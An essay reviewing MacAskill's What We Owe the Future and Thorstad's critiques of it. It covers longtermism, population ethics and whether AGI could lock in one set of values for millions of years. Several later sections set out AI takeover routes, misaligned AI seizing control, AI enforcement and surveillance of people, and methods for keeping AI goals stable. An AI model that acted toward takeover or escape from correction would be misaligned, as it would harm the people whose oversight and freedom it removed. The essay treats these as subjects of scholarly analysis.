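# Thorstad's critique of AGI-enabled value lock-in in What We Owe the Future

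## What does MacAskill claim about AGI and lasting values?

*What We Owe the Future* is a 2022 book by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a research field and movement that looks for the best ways to help others. The book is about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be one of today's main moral priorities. In the fourth chapter, MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could bring about value lock-in. This is a state in which one set of values governs the world and stops changing, for a very long time or for good. People alive shortly before lock-in might help determine which values last. The philosopher David Thorstad questions the book in a series of posts on the blog Reflective Altruism and raises related doubts about longtermism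 in academic papers.

### The three premises

Michael Plant's 2023 review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, lists three premises in MacAskill's case for longtermism: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill supports the first with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a hiker drops a shard of glass on a trail and a child later cuts herself on it. MacAskill holds that the harm is the same whether it happens next week or in a hundred years. The second premise is mostly arithmetic. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he cofounded, he estimated that if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, about a thousand people are still to come for each person alive today.

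MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours that he was less willing to publicly defend "strong longtermism", the view that the long-term future is the most important priority of all. He guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding future generations, and said he would be very happy with 1%.

Hardly anyone denies that the future could be populous, but whether its people count is more contested. Plant points out that nearly everyone in the far future is hypothetical, since our choices affect whether they ever exist, and many philosophers see no loss in a happy life that never begins. This objection mainly weakens the case for preventing extinction. If people are going to exist anyway, it matters whether they live in a flourishing society or under a perpetual dictatorship, and MacAskill can rest much of his case on that. Plant also objects that we cannot make the far future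 better for anyone in particular, because what we do now changes who is born later. MacAskill answers that a world of happier people is better even if it is not better for any particular person. The main dispute is therefore over whether we can make future people's lives go better, which someone could doubt while caring about the far future as much as MacAskill does.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

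In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill assesses long-term effects by three factors. Significance is how much better or worse a state of affairs makes the world, on average, while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much it depended on a particular event, rather than coming about anyway. For example, the extinction of the glyptodonts, armoured mammals that human hunters probably wiped out some 12,000 years ago, may last until the end of the universe. But MacAskill guesses that it was not very contingent, because if one band of hunters had spared the last of them, another band would have killed them. *Jane Eyre*, by contrast, is highly contingent, because if Charlotte Brontë had not written it, nobody would have.

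MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) make the idea more exact in *The significance, persistence, contingency framework*. They define the value an event adds as the change in value per unit of time, multiplied by how long the change lasts, multiplied by the share of that duration attributable to the event.

Suppose a reform makes the world better by 2 units a year and lasts 1,000 years. If it would otherwise have arrived a century later, the reformers can take credit for only a tenth of its duration, so they have added 2 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 200 units. If it would otherwise never have arrived, they have added 2,000. If the reform instead lasts a million years, they have added 2 million units in the second case but still only 200 in the first, because their share of the duration is now only one ten-thousandth. Longer duration does not increase the reformers' contribution if the reform would have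 arrived a century later anyway, so MacAskill needs evidence of both persistence and contingency. He also warns in the online *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future* that, under uncertainty, averaging each factor separately and then multiplying does not in general give the right expected value.

One can improve the future by making civilisation last longer, or by making it better for as long as it lasts. MacAskill uses the term "trajectory change" only for a lasting change in civilisation's average value over time, which is narrower than the definition Nick Beckstead introduced in 2013. Avoiding a bad lock-in counts as a trajectory change because a tyranny might last as long as a utopia. MacAskill guesses that civilisation's continuation has, in expectation, less than 1% of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve, and he infers that trajectory changes have over a hundred times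 the potential upside of keeping civilisation going. He concedes that it is often less clear how to make progress on them.

### History as molten glass

MacAskill compares history to molten glass. Society is still hot and people can blow it into many shapes, but at some point it might cool and set, and its shape will then be much harder to change. Eric Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three claims in this part of the book, all of which he calls contentious: that society is relatively plastic at present, that its future values can be shaped, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

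MacAskill's main evidence for lasting values comes from ancient China. As the Zhou kings lost authority, rival philosophies multiplied in a period historians call the Hundred Schools of Thought. Confucians taught self-cultivation, ritual and obedience to parents and rulers. Mohists held that people should care about others as much as about themselves, and some of them formed paramilitary groups to defend weaker cities. Legalists believed that people are selfish, and they wanted heavy punishments and a powerful state. The Qin, influenced by Legalism, conquered China in 221 BC. They burned books and executed scholars, but their dynasty fell fifteen years after the conquest. Under the next dynasty, the Han, Confucianism became the state doctrine. According to A Happier World, a video channel with a series on the book, every later dynasty embraced it until the last one ended in 1912.

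MacAskill qualifies this story in his endnotes. Few of the "schools" were organised, and later writers applied the label "Legalist". He follows the historian Liang Cai on the timing of the Confucian victory: Emperor Wu, who usually gets the credit, employed only six Confucian officials in half a century, while twelve reached leading positions during Emperor Xuan's twenty-five years. He considers survey evidence that Confucian values persist in the region only suggestive. He also dropped a passage on "persistence studies", a literature that traces present-day differences to events centuries ago, because he commissioned a review of it and was not confident enough in the literature's findings.

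The case is therefore good evidence for something weaker than lock-in. A doctrine that could easily have lost governed public life for most of two thousand years. But it governed only one region, left private religion to Buddhism and Daoism, and eventually lost its hold on the state. Two thousand years is also 0.2% of the million years in MacAskill's subtitle.

MacAskill's main example of contingency is the abolition of slavery. He cites later economic history against the familiar view, which goes back to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. In 1805–06, just before Parliament abolished the slave trade, British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, worth about 4% of national income. Emancipation in 1833 cost taxpayers £20 million in compensation to the planters, and over the next four years British consumers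 paid 48% more for sugar than in the last four years of slavery. If economics did not force the change, the campaigners may have been indispensable. MacAskill offers a loose estimate of the contingency. If history were rerun a hundred times, he thinks it more likely than not that in between ten and ninety of the reruns, at least 1% of the world's people would still be enslaved at today's level of technology.

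MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Brown, who wrote in *Moral Capital* that the British antislavery movement was in key respects a historical accident. In conversation with MacAskill, Brown took back the word "accident" because abolition had many causes and was not random.

In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Matthew Wyman-McCarthy, a historian of slavery, largely agrees with MacAskill's chapter. Almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. But Wyman-McCarthy thinks Brown and MacAskill differ in emphasis. Brown stresses the historical moment, when the American Revolution gave antislavery a political salience and moral legitimacy it had lacked, and defeat left Britons unusually open to reforming their empire. MacAskill puts more weight on the choices of activists. Both think context and commitment were needed,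 but the relative importance of each matters to anyone who hopes to copy the abolitionists. MacAskill's hero is the Quaker Benjamin Lay, who saw slavery in Barbados in the 1720s and set about converting his fellow Quakers to antislavery. The mass movement began only in the late 1780s, after a war that abolitionists had not brought about.

Plant thinks the contingency of abolition is too small in any case. He observes that in other rights movements, lots of people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by a generous 300 years, that would be a magnificent achievement, but 300 years is a tiny fraction of a million. MacAskill therefore needs a cause, not yet seen in history, that could make values last almost permanently rather than for centuries, and he proposes AGI.

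### The argument from AGI

The argument of the fourth chapter goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone can copy software exactly. An AGI could back itself up and move to new machines as the old ones wore out, so it need never die.
2. AGI could make technological progress so fast that one group (a country, a company, or the AI systems themselves) gains dominance over everyone else.
3. Those in power could therefore entrench their values, with undying agents to carry them out and no rival strong enough to dislodge them.

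Death has always helped to end regimes, because successors have their own ideas. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes three ways in which MacAskill thinks AGI could remove that limit. People might build agents whose goals closely match their own. They might specify in detail the future they want and hard-code it as an AGI's goal. Or they might "upload" themselves by emulating a human brain in software, so that the same ruler could remain in power indefinitely. MacAskill's endnotes refer to a longer technical defence, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, on the further question of whether such systems would keep their goals fixed.

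MacAskill argues that AI could speed up progress by doing research, which is now limited by the supply of human researchers. He draws on a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which growth keeps accelerating until it meets physical limits, if a country can keep producing AI workers and those workers keep improving. This result depends on how easily AI can substitute for everything else in production, because an economy may grow only as fast as whatever is essential and hard to improve. If growth did take off in one place, that economy would quickly outgrow the others. After a decade, an economy that doubled every year would be about seven hundred times the size of one that started level and doubled every nineteen years, the time the world economy took to double most recently.

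Tyrants are not the only people who might want to entrench their values. MacAskill quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that even reasonable moral views often imply that they should be locked in, since a tempting rival might otherwise take over. MacAskill also claims that once a single value system dominates the globe, conquest and competition no longer push values to change.

MacAskill leaves open who would lock in their values. It could be a state that uses AGI to conquer the others, or a private company with power like that the East India Company once held over much of India. It could also be AI with goals nobody intended, whether one system that rapidly outstrips all of humanity, as in the scenario Nick Bostrom made famous in *Superintelligence*, or many systems in a slower scenario. MacAskill adds that several AI systems short of full AGI might together have the same effect. He also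 describes a more gradual route through cultural evolution, in which some cultures outgrow, absorb or defeat the rest until the world converges.

In an endnote, MacAskill gives estimates that he warns are extraordinarily uncertain. Provided civilisation does not end first, he puts the chance of value lock-in at above 80% at some point and above 10% this century. These estimates cover more than the definition given earlier, because he does not assume that a single value system gets locked in. He puts the chance that misaligned AI takes control this century at around 3%, and says he worries much more about the lock-in of bad human values.

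The chapter relies on AGI forecasts that are now old. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compares the computing power needed to train an AI with various biological benchmarks, gave a 50% chance of AGI by about 2050. More aggressive assumptions moved that date to 2040, and more conservative ones to 2090. Tom Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance by 2036. By the time of a later interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill had shifted his own work to AGI. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he argues that events likely to happen within our lifetimes could have extremely persistent effects.

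### Keeping options open

MacAskill wants a morally exploratory world, one that keeps its options open, avoids even small lock-ins and lets better ideas win by argument. He prefers this to finding the right values and locking them in, because he doubts that anyone has them yet. Such a world would have free speech, easier migration, and political experiments such as charter cities, autonomous communities with their own laws. His model is Shenzhen, a special economic zone in China where annual income per person rose from $122 in 1980 to $29,498 in 2019, though he notes that on average such zones have not outgrown their host countries. His ideal is a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which a world safe from catastrophe works out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible.

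MacAskill recognises that preventing a thorough lock-in of values requires locking in some institutions and ideas, such as free debate. He calls this the lock-in paradox. He also considers international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous, by analogy with antitrust law. Hanson thinks the proposal is dangerous because any body strong enough to restrain competition between nations, or to keep the world in a period of reflection for centuries, could itself freeze values. He complains that MacAskill does not consider this risk. MacAskill accepts some central restraint because he thinks leaving things alone is no safer. In his view, cultural competition would favour whichever ideologies build the strongest armies and suppress the others.

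## What does Thorstad's review series object to?

Thorstad's series is mostly about other people's reviews of the book, whereas Hanson and Schliesser reviewed the book itself. The series appears on a blog he started in December 2022, when he was a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for academic work on how to do the most good. In 2023 he moved to Vanderbilt University as an assistant professor.

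He is an unusual critic because he agrees with effective altruists about so much. Thorstad (2023), in *Blog update*, lists views that he accepts or finds sympathetic, including:

- consequentialism, which judges acts by their results;
- totalism, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains in total, so an extra happy life makes the world better;
- expected value maximisation, which weighs each possible result by its probability;
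- fanaticism, on which a tiny chance of an enormous gain can outweigh a sure but modest one.

In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) recalls that when he arrived in Oxford in 2020, people there widely thought that such views led almost inevitably to longtermism. He says the main aim of his research on longtermism is to show that they do not. He doubts both longtermism and the claim that humanity now faces high levels of existential risk. He wants to change effective altruism for the better but does not count himself a member. He dropped the blog's first name, *Ineffective Altruism*, because it came across as harsher than he had intended.

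### Three posts and a long pause

Each post in "Academics review *What We Owe the Future*" draws lessons from one academic's review. Part 1, on Kieran Setiya's review, covers population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. Part 2, on Richard Chappell's, covers the value of future people, the relation between longtermism and total utilitarianism, and existential risk. Part 3, on Regina Rini's, covers the demands longtermism makes on us, cluelessness (being unable to tell whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance), and the inscrutability of existential risk.

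Only Part 1 was out when Thorstad announced the blog. By May 2023 all three parts had appeared and he had paused the series, intending to resume once scholarly journals published good enough reviews. In December 2024 he expected the pause to last. The book was by then several years old, and he was unimpressed by the quality of many recent reviews.

Thorstad doesn't list AGI or value lock-in among the series' topics in either update. Going by these summaries, no part of the series is devoted to MacAskill's fourth chapter, so the usual description of the series as a critique of AGI lock-in overstates what it covers. Only Part 3 has topics that bear on whether people today can shape the distant future. Thorstad argues against runaway machine intelligence, and against the idea that we can often predictably improve the far future, in his academic papers and in separate blog series that summarise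 them. He thinks much of his academic work is significantly better than his blogging, so the papers are the fairer test of his position.

### Setiya on creating people

In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a *Boston Review* essay, Setiya (2022) objects to how longtermists add up lives. Setiya imagines a choice between saving a million people today and reducing the probability of premature human extinction by one in a million. If human survival means at least 8 trillion more lives, the second option saves 8 million in expectation. A utilitarian should therefore let the million die, and should even kill them if that reduced the risk by the same amount and had no other bad effects. Setiya calls utilitarianism a radically counterintuitive moral view.

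Nearly all of the 8 trillion are people who would never exist if humanity died out. Setiya defends the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that creating a person with a good enough life makes the world neither better nor worse. If he is right, the main loss in a sudden extinction is the deaths of the people then alive. With about 8 billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, so saving the million is far better. City Journal also reports Setiya's point that it is natural to think losing 99% of the world's people would be almost as bad as losing everyone. Someone who values all the lives that might follow will think extinction far worse.

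MacAskill acknowledges that population ethics "greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation" (quoted in Crooked Timber, 2023). A journal review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe to the Future*, counts five arguments against neutrality in the book.

One of the five starts from the fact that our choices change who is later born, so a good policy gives the future different, happier people. We still think the policy improved the future, and MacAskill infers from this that adding happier people must be good. But the example shows only that if there are going to be people, it is better that they be happy, not that having happy people is better than having nobody.

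The last argument, which the reviewer thinks the most sophisticated, comes from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Lives*. In outline:

1. If neutrality is true, staying childless is exactly as good as having a child with a good life.
2. It is also exactly as good as having a child with an even better life.
3. So having the child with the good life is exactly as good as having the child with the better one, which is false.

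Setiya replies that neutrality means having a child and staying childless are "on a par", so neither is better, but they aren't exactly equally good. He suggests that being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, but that this doesn't imply that a philosopher's pay makes no difference to how good the job is. If parity works like this, having either of two possible children can be on a par with having none, even if one child's life would be better than the other's.

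### Neutrality and lock-in

The same reply works for whole civilisations. Suppose humanity has three possible futures: it dies out, it survives for a million years under a dreary but bearable tyranny, or it survives just as long, with the same number of people, in a free and flourishing society. On Setiya's view, leaving aside the deaths of those now alive, extinction can be on a par with each of the other two. He can still hold that the free society is better than the tyranny.

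So Thorstad's defence of neutrality still allows the comparison MacAskill needs for lock-in. If the 8 trillion people will exist whatever we do, reducing the chance of their living under the tyranny by one in a million would spare 8 million people in expectation. This figure is the same whether or not creating extra people has value.

If the tyranny were bad enough, the lock-in case would be even stronger. Neutrality applies only to lives that are good enough, and most people who accept it think that creating a miserable person makes the world worse. They could therefore consistently regard a permanent, miserable tyranny as worse than extinction.

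Neutrality does cause MacAskill some trouble, though. My three futures had equal populations wherever anyone survived. But if the tyranny had ten times as many people as the free society, and their lives were bearable, someone who accepts neutrality might be unable to say which future was better overall.

The exact form of neutrality matters too. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, keeps the claim that a world without an extra happy person is exactly as good as one with that person, but only under restrictions. One is that no other outcome would be better still for the added people. This blocks Broome's argument, because the child with the merely good life could have had the better one. But the people born under a tyranny would mostly not be the people born in a free society, so a restriction about what is better for the same people does not obviously give us a reason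 to prefer the free society. Roberts notes that this restriction can be relaxed in various ways, and anyone combining her view with MacAskill's worry about lock-in would probably have to relax it.

A stricter view than neutrality about adding people would further weaken the case for avoiding lock-in. If an outcome can be better only by being better for someone in particular, avoiding lock-in is no improvement for the different people who would live instead. In *Neutrality about creating good lives*, the philosopher Katie Steele (2022) distinguishes a general longtermism, which requires us to count even very distant consequences when ranking our options, from its most famous application, the call to reduce "futuristic" threats. That call follows only with further moral and empirical assumptions. One can be neutral about creating good lives and still count distant consequences, since those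 include how well people live.

### Chappell's defence

In *Review of What We Owe the Future*, Chappell (2022) finds the book's case for longtermism compelling. He treats avoiding value lock-in as one of its two key arguments, alongside reducing the risk of extinction from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and unaligned AI. He also stresses the need to expand the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests we take into account.

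His account of lock-in is useful because it makes the danger plausible. He describes lock-in as settling too early on values that might be harmful or incomplete. Even a decent society, with no tyrant, could do this if it were confident in its views, and past societies have been confident about slavery. This supports MacAskill's preference for keeping options open, but it does not by itself show that values adopted too early would last for a million years, or that AGI would make them last that long.

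Chappell also answers Setiya directly in *Puzzles for Everyone*, accusing him of offering a false choice between neutrality and total utilitarianism, when MacAskill's longtermism is much weaker than total utilitarianism. Setiya rejects the total view because it implies the repugnant conclusion, that a big enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one in utopia. Chappell thinks neutrality has worse implications. On that view, a future utopia would be no better, judged in advance, than a barren rock, and a good enough party for people now alive could make up for the loss of everyone who would have come after them. He suggests imagining Cleopatra making that choice thousands of years ago to see what is wrong with it.

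Chappell also doubts that neutrality avoids the repugnant conclusion, because it makes utopia and the vast drab population merely on a par. He adds that hardly anyone is neutral about whether to die now or live many more wonderful years, so we already believe that creating good times can be valuable. There are other ways to resist the conclusion. On some views extra lives count for less as the population grows, and on others only sufficiently good lives improve the world. Chappell admits that these views have drawbacks too.

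I find the barren rock more persuasive than the party. A commenter on Chappell's post pointed out that neutrality does not imply we should end humanity if existing people want it to continue, and most do. Another worried that giving value to new lives would let them outweigh serious losses to existing people. Chappell answers that we may give some priority to ourselves and those close to us without denying that new lives have value, just as we may keep both kidneys without denying the value of the person who needs one.

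Chappell makes a similar reply about calculations in which tiny probabilities decide the result. He cites Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who showed that every theory of risky choice has at least one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or intransitivity. A reckless theory lets a tiny chance of a huge prize dominate. A timid theory recommends passing up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. An intransitive theory can rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C. So although Setiya's case of a million deaths is awkward for utilitarians, rejecting utilitarianism does not solve the problem.

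Thorstad's stated sympathies are closer to Chappell's side than to Setiya's on both questions. A totalist thinks that extra happy lives make the world better, and someone sympathetic to fanaticism cannot easily object when a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweighs a likely smaller one. Part 1 of the series may draw useful lessons from Setiya, but Thorstad's own disagreement with MacAskill is mostly about MacAskill's third premise, that we can make future people's lives go better.

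### Rini, cluelessness and the inscrutable

The topics Thorstad lists for his post on Rini come closer to that premise, though one of them, demandingness, doesn't challenge it. The demandingness objection is that a moral theory requires too much of us. If trillions of future people count as much as we do, almost any sacrifice now might seem justified. But a duty can be exhausting even if it rests on true beliefs about what we can achieve. MacAskill can also point out that he would be very happy if society spent 1% of its resources on the long-term future, which would be far from ruinous.

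Cluelessness is a more serious problem for MacAskill. Even if AGI could make values last, people trying to prevent a bad lock-in might not know whether their efforts would help or hurt. His best answer is a morally exploratory world, in which later generations could correct us. But this may not be enough because, as Hanson objects, an authority strong enough to keep options open could also close them. MacAskill has to show that the risk of inaction is larger, which he can't do by appealing to a general preference for flexibility.

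Thorstad's other topic is the inscrutability of existential risk. Elsewhere he calls this challenge a "regression to the inscrutable" in theorising about such risks. The Bio(un)ethical podcast episode *David Thorstad* defines existential risks as threats that could permanently destroy humanity's future or drastically curtail it. Thorstad's summaries do not extend the worry to lock-in, but it is reasonable to do so, because a permanent tyranny would fit that definition. MacAskill, for example, puts the chance of lock-in this century above 10%, and it is hard to say what observation would move a careful person from 10% to 1%, or to 40%.

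Weak evidence for a probability estimate does not show that the true probability is lower. In his academic work, Thorstad does not publish his own probabilities for the claims he criticises, because he does not think his arguments give adequate grounds for doing so. When he calls the case for a claim inconclusive, he leaves readers to decide how unlikely the claim is. But a reader commenting on his 2023 update noticed that people who know very little about a risk tend to pick a figure between 1% and 90%, even though such thin evidence is also compatible with figures far below 1%. MacAskill's 10% could be an example of that habit. Finding out requires examining the mechanism he proposes and whether AGI could do what he says.

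## Could AGI keep one set of values in power for millions of years?

The fullest defence of MacAskill's mechanism is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve many different sets of values in detail, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so their argument does not depend on superintelligence. Lock-in would last only if the values survived intact, AI systems kept acting on them, and nobody could stop those systems.

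### Storing the values

Writing lets the dead influence the living, but it leaves out most of what they thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology raises. Finnveden and colleagues think a future institution could store a whole mind instead, either an emulated human or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant. Later generations could then ask it about new cases.

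Digital error correction would keep the stored mind from decaying. The simplest method is to store several copies of each bit and use the value that most of them share. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

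This seems right for random hardware faults. It does nothing about a mistake in the original mind, because every copy would share it.

### Keeping AI loyal

A stored goal is useless unless AI systems pursue it. Finnveden and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the alignment problem of getting AI to do what its developers intend. But they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, and an institution that already dominated the world could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban competing AI.

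They are less sure about drift. An AI has to learn about the world in order to act in it, and if its goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, as human goals seem to be, then learning might change them. Error correction cannot help, because the hardware would be working perfectly. They suggest several precautions:

- restart the original AI for important decisions, and tell it only what it needs to know;
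- give several restarted copies the facts in different orders, and see whether they agree;
- reset working systems often, and have copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more.

MacAskill compares the first precaution to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If some argument kept corrupting the ghosts, the institution could stop them from hearing it. In the extreme case, the institution could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress. An incoherent ideology might then last because nobody was allowed to notice that it was incoherent.

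### Holding off rivals

Governments have usually fallen to invasion, the death of a leader, social change or rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and an army of loyal AI systems would not age or rebel. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI to watch each person. On one estimate, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect the price to fall.

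"AGI and Lock-In" treats natural disasters as a minor threat to lock-in. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger the whole world mainly by blotting out the sun and killing crops, and AI does not need food. The paper treats cybersecurity as a greater concern, since a hack might do worldwide damage to a centralised system when it could not do so to a decentralised one. It also counts alien civilisations as a possible threat, because they might be stronger than ours when we meet them.

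Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself, and they say that almost nobody might want an institution whose goal they could never change. They call the arguments about storage and disruption solid, and the one about loyalty somewhat less certain. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to stagnate could manage that without much new knowledge.

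They do offer some reasons to expect attempts at lock-in. Rulers often want lasting influence, and a group that would never agree to permanent rule might still invest in a few decades of security. But a reader could accept every technical step and still think lock-in unlikely.

### MacAskill's weaker thesis

In his 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill looks for effects that could easily have failed to occur, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse. These effects don't require a world whose values never change. For example, whether the US or China becomes dominant after superintelligence might matter in the long run, even if the winner's system of government later changes beyond recognition. He sees no sharp line between this kind of path-dependence and lock-in.

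He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, which means that by 2100 we will have resolved much of our present uncertainty about how well things will go. He attributes most of the reduction to things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

Some of his mechanisms do not need a world government. People might design their successors, human or artificial, to share their values. A dictator who designed his subjects to love him would not need to spy on them. A religious zealot might edit his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely, and many groups could each keep their own values.

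MacAskill also thinks the process could start well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. Suppose the leaders of a world government can probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those 10 years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he applies the same idea to something he would welcome, where people use a short period of moral reflection to bring about a longer one.

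### The arithmetic of permanence

To see how stable such a regime would have to be, suppose it has the same chance *h* of ending in every century. It then lasts *n* centuries with probability (1 − *h*)^*n*. A million years is 10,000 centuries. The figures below are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Chance of ending, per century | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|
| 5%, constant | effectively zero |
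| 0.1%, constant | about 0.005% |
| 0.01%, constant | about 37% |
| 10% at first, halving every century | about 81% |
| 10% at first, halving until it reaches 0.1% | about 0.004% |

Confucianism dominated Chinese public life for about twenty centuries, which suggests a risk like the one in the first row. A regime fifty times safer than that would still almost certainly fail. The fourth row starts with a higher risk than any of the constant-risk rows, but the risk shrinks so quickly that 81% is also the chance of lasting forever. The last row is the same until the risk stops falling, after which the regime is again bound to fail.

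So the dispute is over whether the hazard falls, and by how much. Escape velocity implies that it does, but "probably" staying in power is too vague to put a number on. If each of MacAskill's doubling terms carried a 10% chance of failure, the regime would have about a 17% chance of surviving the seventeen terms needed to reach a million years. If the chance of failure were 1% per term, its chance of surviving that long would be about 84%.

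A sceptic has to be quite confident to dismiss the possibility of million-year lock-in. Someone who gives the fourth row a 20% chance of being right, and the second row 80%, should put the overall chance of lock-in lasting that long at about 16%.

Finnveden and colleagues make a similar argument about entering lock-in, though without numbers. If the world had, for example, a constant 0.1% chance per century of falling into a permanent state, it would almost certainly do so within a million years. But that would most likely happen many centuries from now, and people alive today would have no special influence over which state it is. MacAskill needs lock-in to come soon for them to have that influence.

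### Does lock-in need a sudden takeover?

Hanson thinks immortality does little to support MacAskill's case for lock-in. Bacteria were until recently thought immortal, yet they compete all the time. Cities, firms and nations can outlive their members, but their values change, and software rots even though it doesn't have to die. He thinks lock-in would require a power to keep its own values stable and also take over the world. Of MacAskill's scenarios, he thinks only "foom", in which one AI rapidly outgrows everyone else, is even remotely capable of this, and he is sceptical of foom.

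Thorstad is right about immortality. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, so most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing.

But the case for lock-in rests on more than immortality. Unlike a city, an AI institution might be able to restore its founders from a backup and ask them whether its current officials are still loyal. Software that constantly tested and repaired itself would also be less likely to rot. Nobody has run such an institution for even a decade, so Hanson can reasonably doubt that these precautions would work, but none of his examples used them.

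Dominance also doesn't have to be sudden. A country could outgrow its rivals over several decades, or great powers could sign a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it. MacAskill thinks each side could inspect the other's systems to check that they would uphold the treaty, given enough progress in interpreting AI. Both routes are slower than foom and give opponents more time to react. Hanson also expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which would rule out lock-in "for ever" but still leave time for it to last millions of years.

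### Is the glass really molten?

Schliesser complains that MacAskill never offers a measure of social plasticity. MacAskill says that many worldviews are competing today, yet elsewhere in the book he describes a single global culture. Schliesser also points out that China's Hundred Schools of Thought flourished during the Warring States period, when no empire could impose one doctrine. He would use institutions to explain why some societies stay plural, and he thinks MacAskill attributes too much to technology. Technology need not make values more alike, since writing, for example, greatly increased the variety of ideas.

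The missing measure is a problem for MacAskill's claim that now is the time to act. If our values have largely converged already, later lock-in might preserve roughly what would have prevailed anyway. It would then be less contingent, though just as persistent.

The point about technology is weaker. MacAskill's argument requires only that AGI help whoever holds power to stay in power, not that it favour one ideology. The same tools could serve a liberal democracy or a theocracy.

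Schliesser's best objection is political. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an agreement among most of the great powers, and he calls it utopian to expect something close to world peace under the stress of climate change. Finnveden and colleagues can answer that they chose the agreement as one case in which stability would be feasible, and that it may not be necessary. Conquest would also produce a dominant power, but the conqueror would first have to survive a war between nuclear states. A world left divided would keep the foreign rivals that their third step removes. Schliesser gives a good reason to assign lock-in a lower probability, though he has not shown that it is impossible.

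### Values that win by competing

If nobody takes over, competition continues. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether good values might then lose to worse ones, even after people have learned to align AI. He sets aside arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off, because all sides have a reason to negotiate an end to them.

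His harder case is what he calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Normally an agent with good values could copy a ruthless rival's strategy and then use the resources it gained for better ends. It could not fully copy a locust, which might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything else would fall behind. Bargaining would not help either, because the locust would not want to stop racing.

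Competition between groups is a problem for MacAskill's decentralised routes to lock-in. Many groups might each fix their values and then lose to the group whose values were most competitive. The result could be very stable, but people today would have had little say in it. Hanson likewise distinguishes takeover from evolutionary convergence, and accuses MacAskill of confusing them.

The best reply is that competition might stop before the locusts win. A coalition that was already dominant could suppress them, and settlers could keep their star systems if defence was easy enough. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours the defender. He thinks the best futures would require much restraint on competition, but he is unsure that anyone could maintain it, and he shares Hanson's fear of the control it would require.

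### How soon, and how fast?

None of the objections so far depends on when AGI arrives. Finnveden and colleagues could be right about lock-in even if AGI were two centuries away, but MacAskill could not then say that events in our lifetimes would probably settle so much. He assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and that it would set off explosive technological progress.

Thorstad disputes that second assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks that a claim this strong needs equally strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research can also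 go only as fast as its slowest essential step, and hardware will run into physical limits. Huge increases in computing power often produce only modest gains in performance, as they have in chess.

An intelligence explosion could happen even if new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles the research it can do in a year. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 0.75 times as long, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If each doubling takes three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down. Thorstad's argument therefore works only if research returns diminish fast enough or some other bottleneck limits progress.

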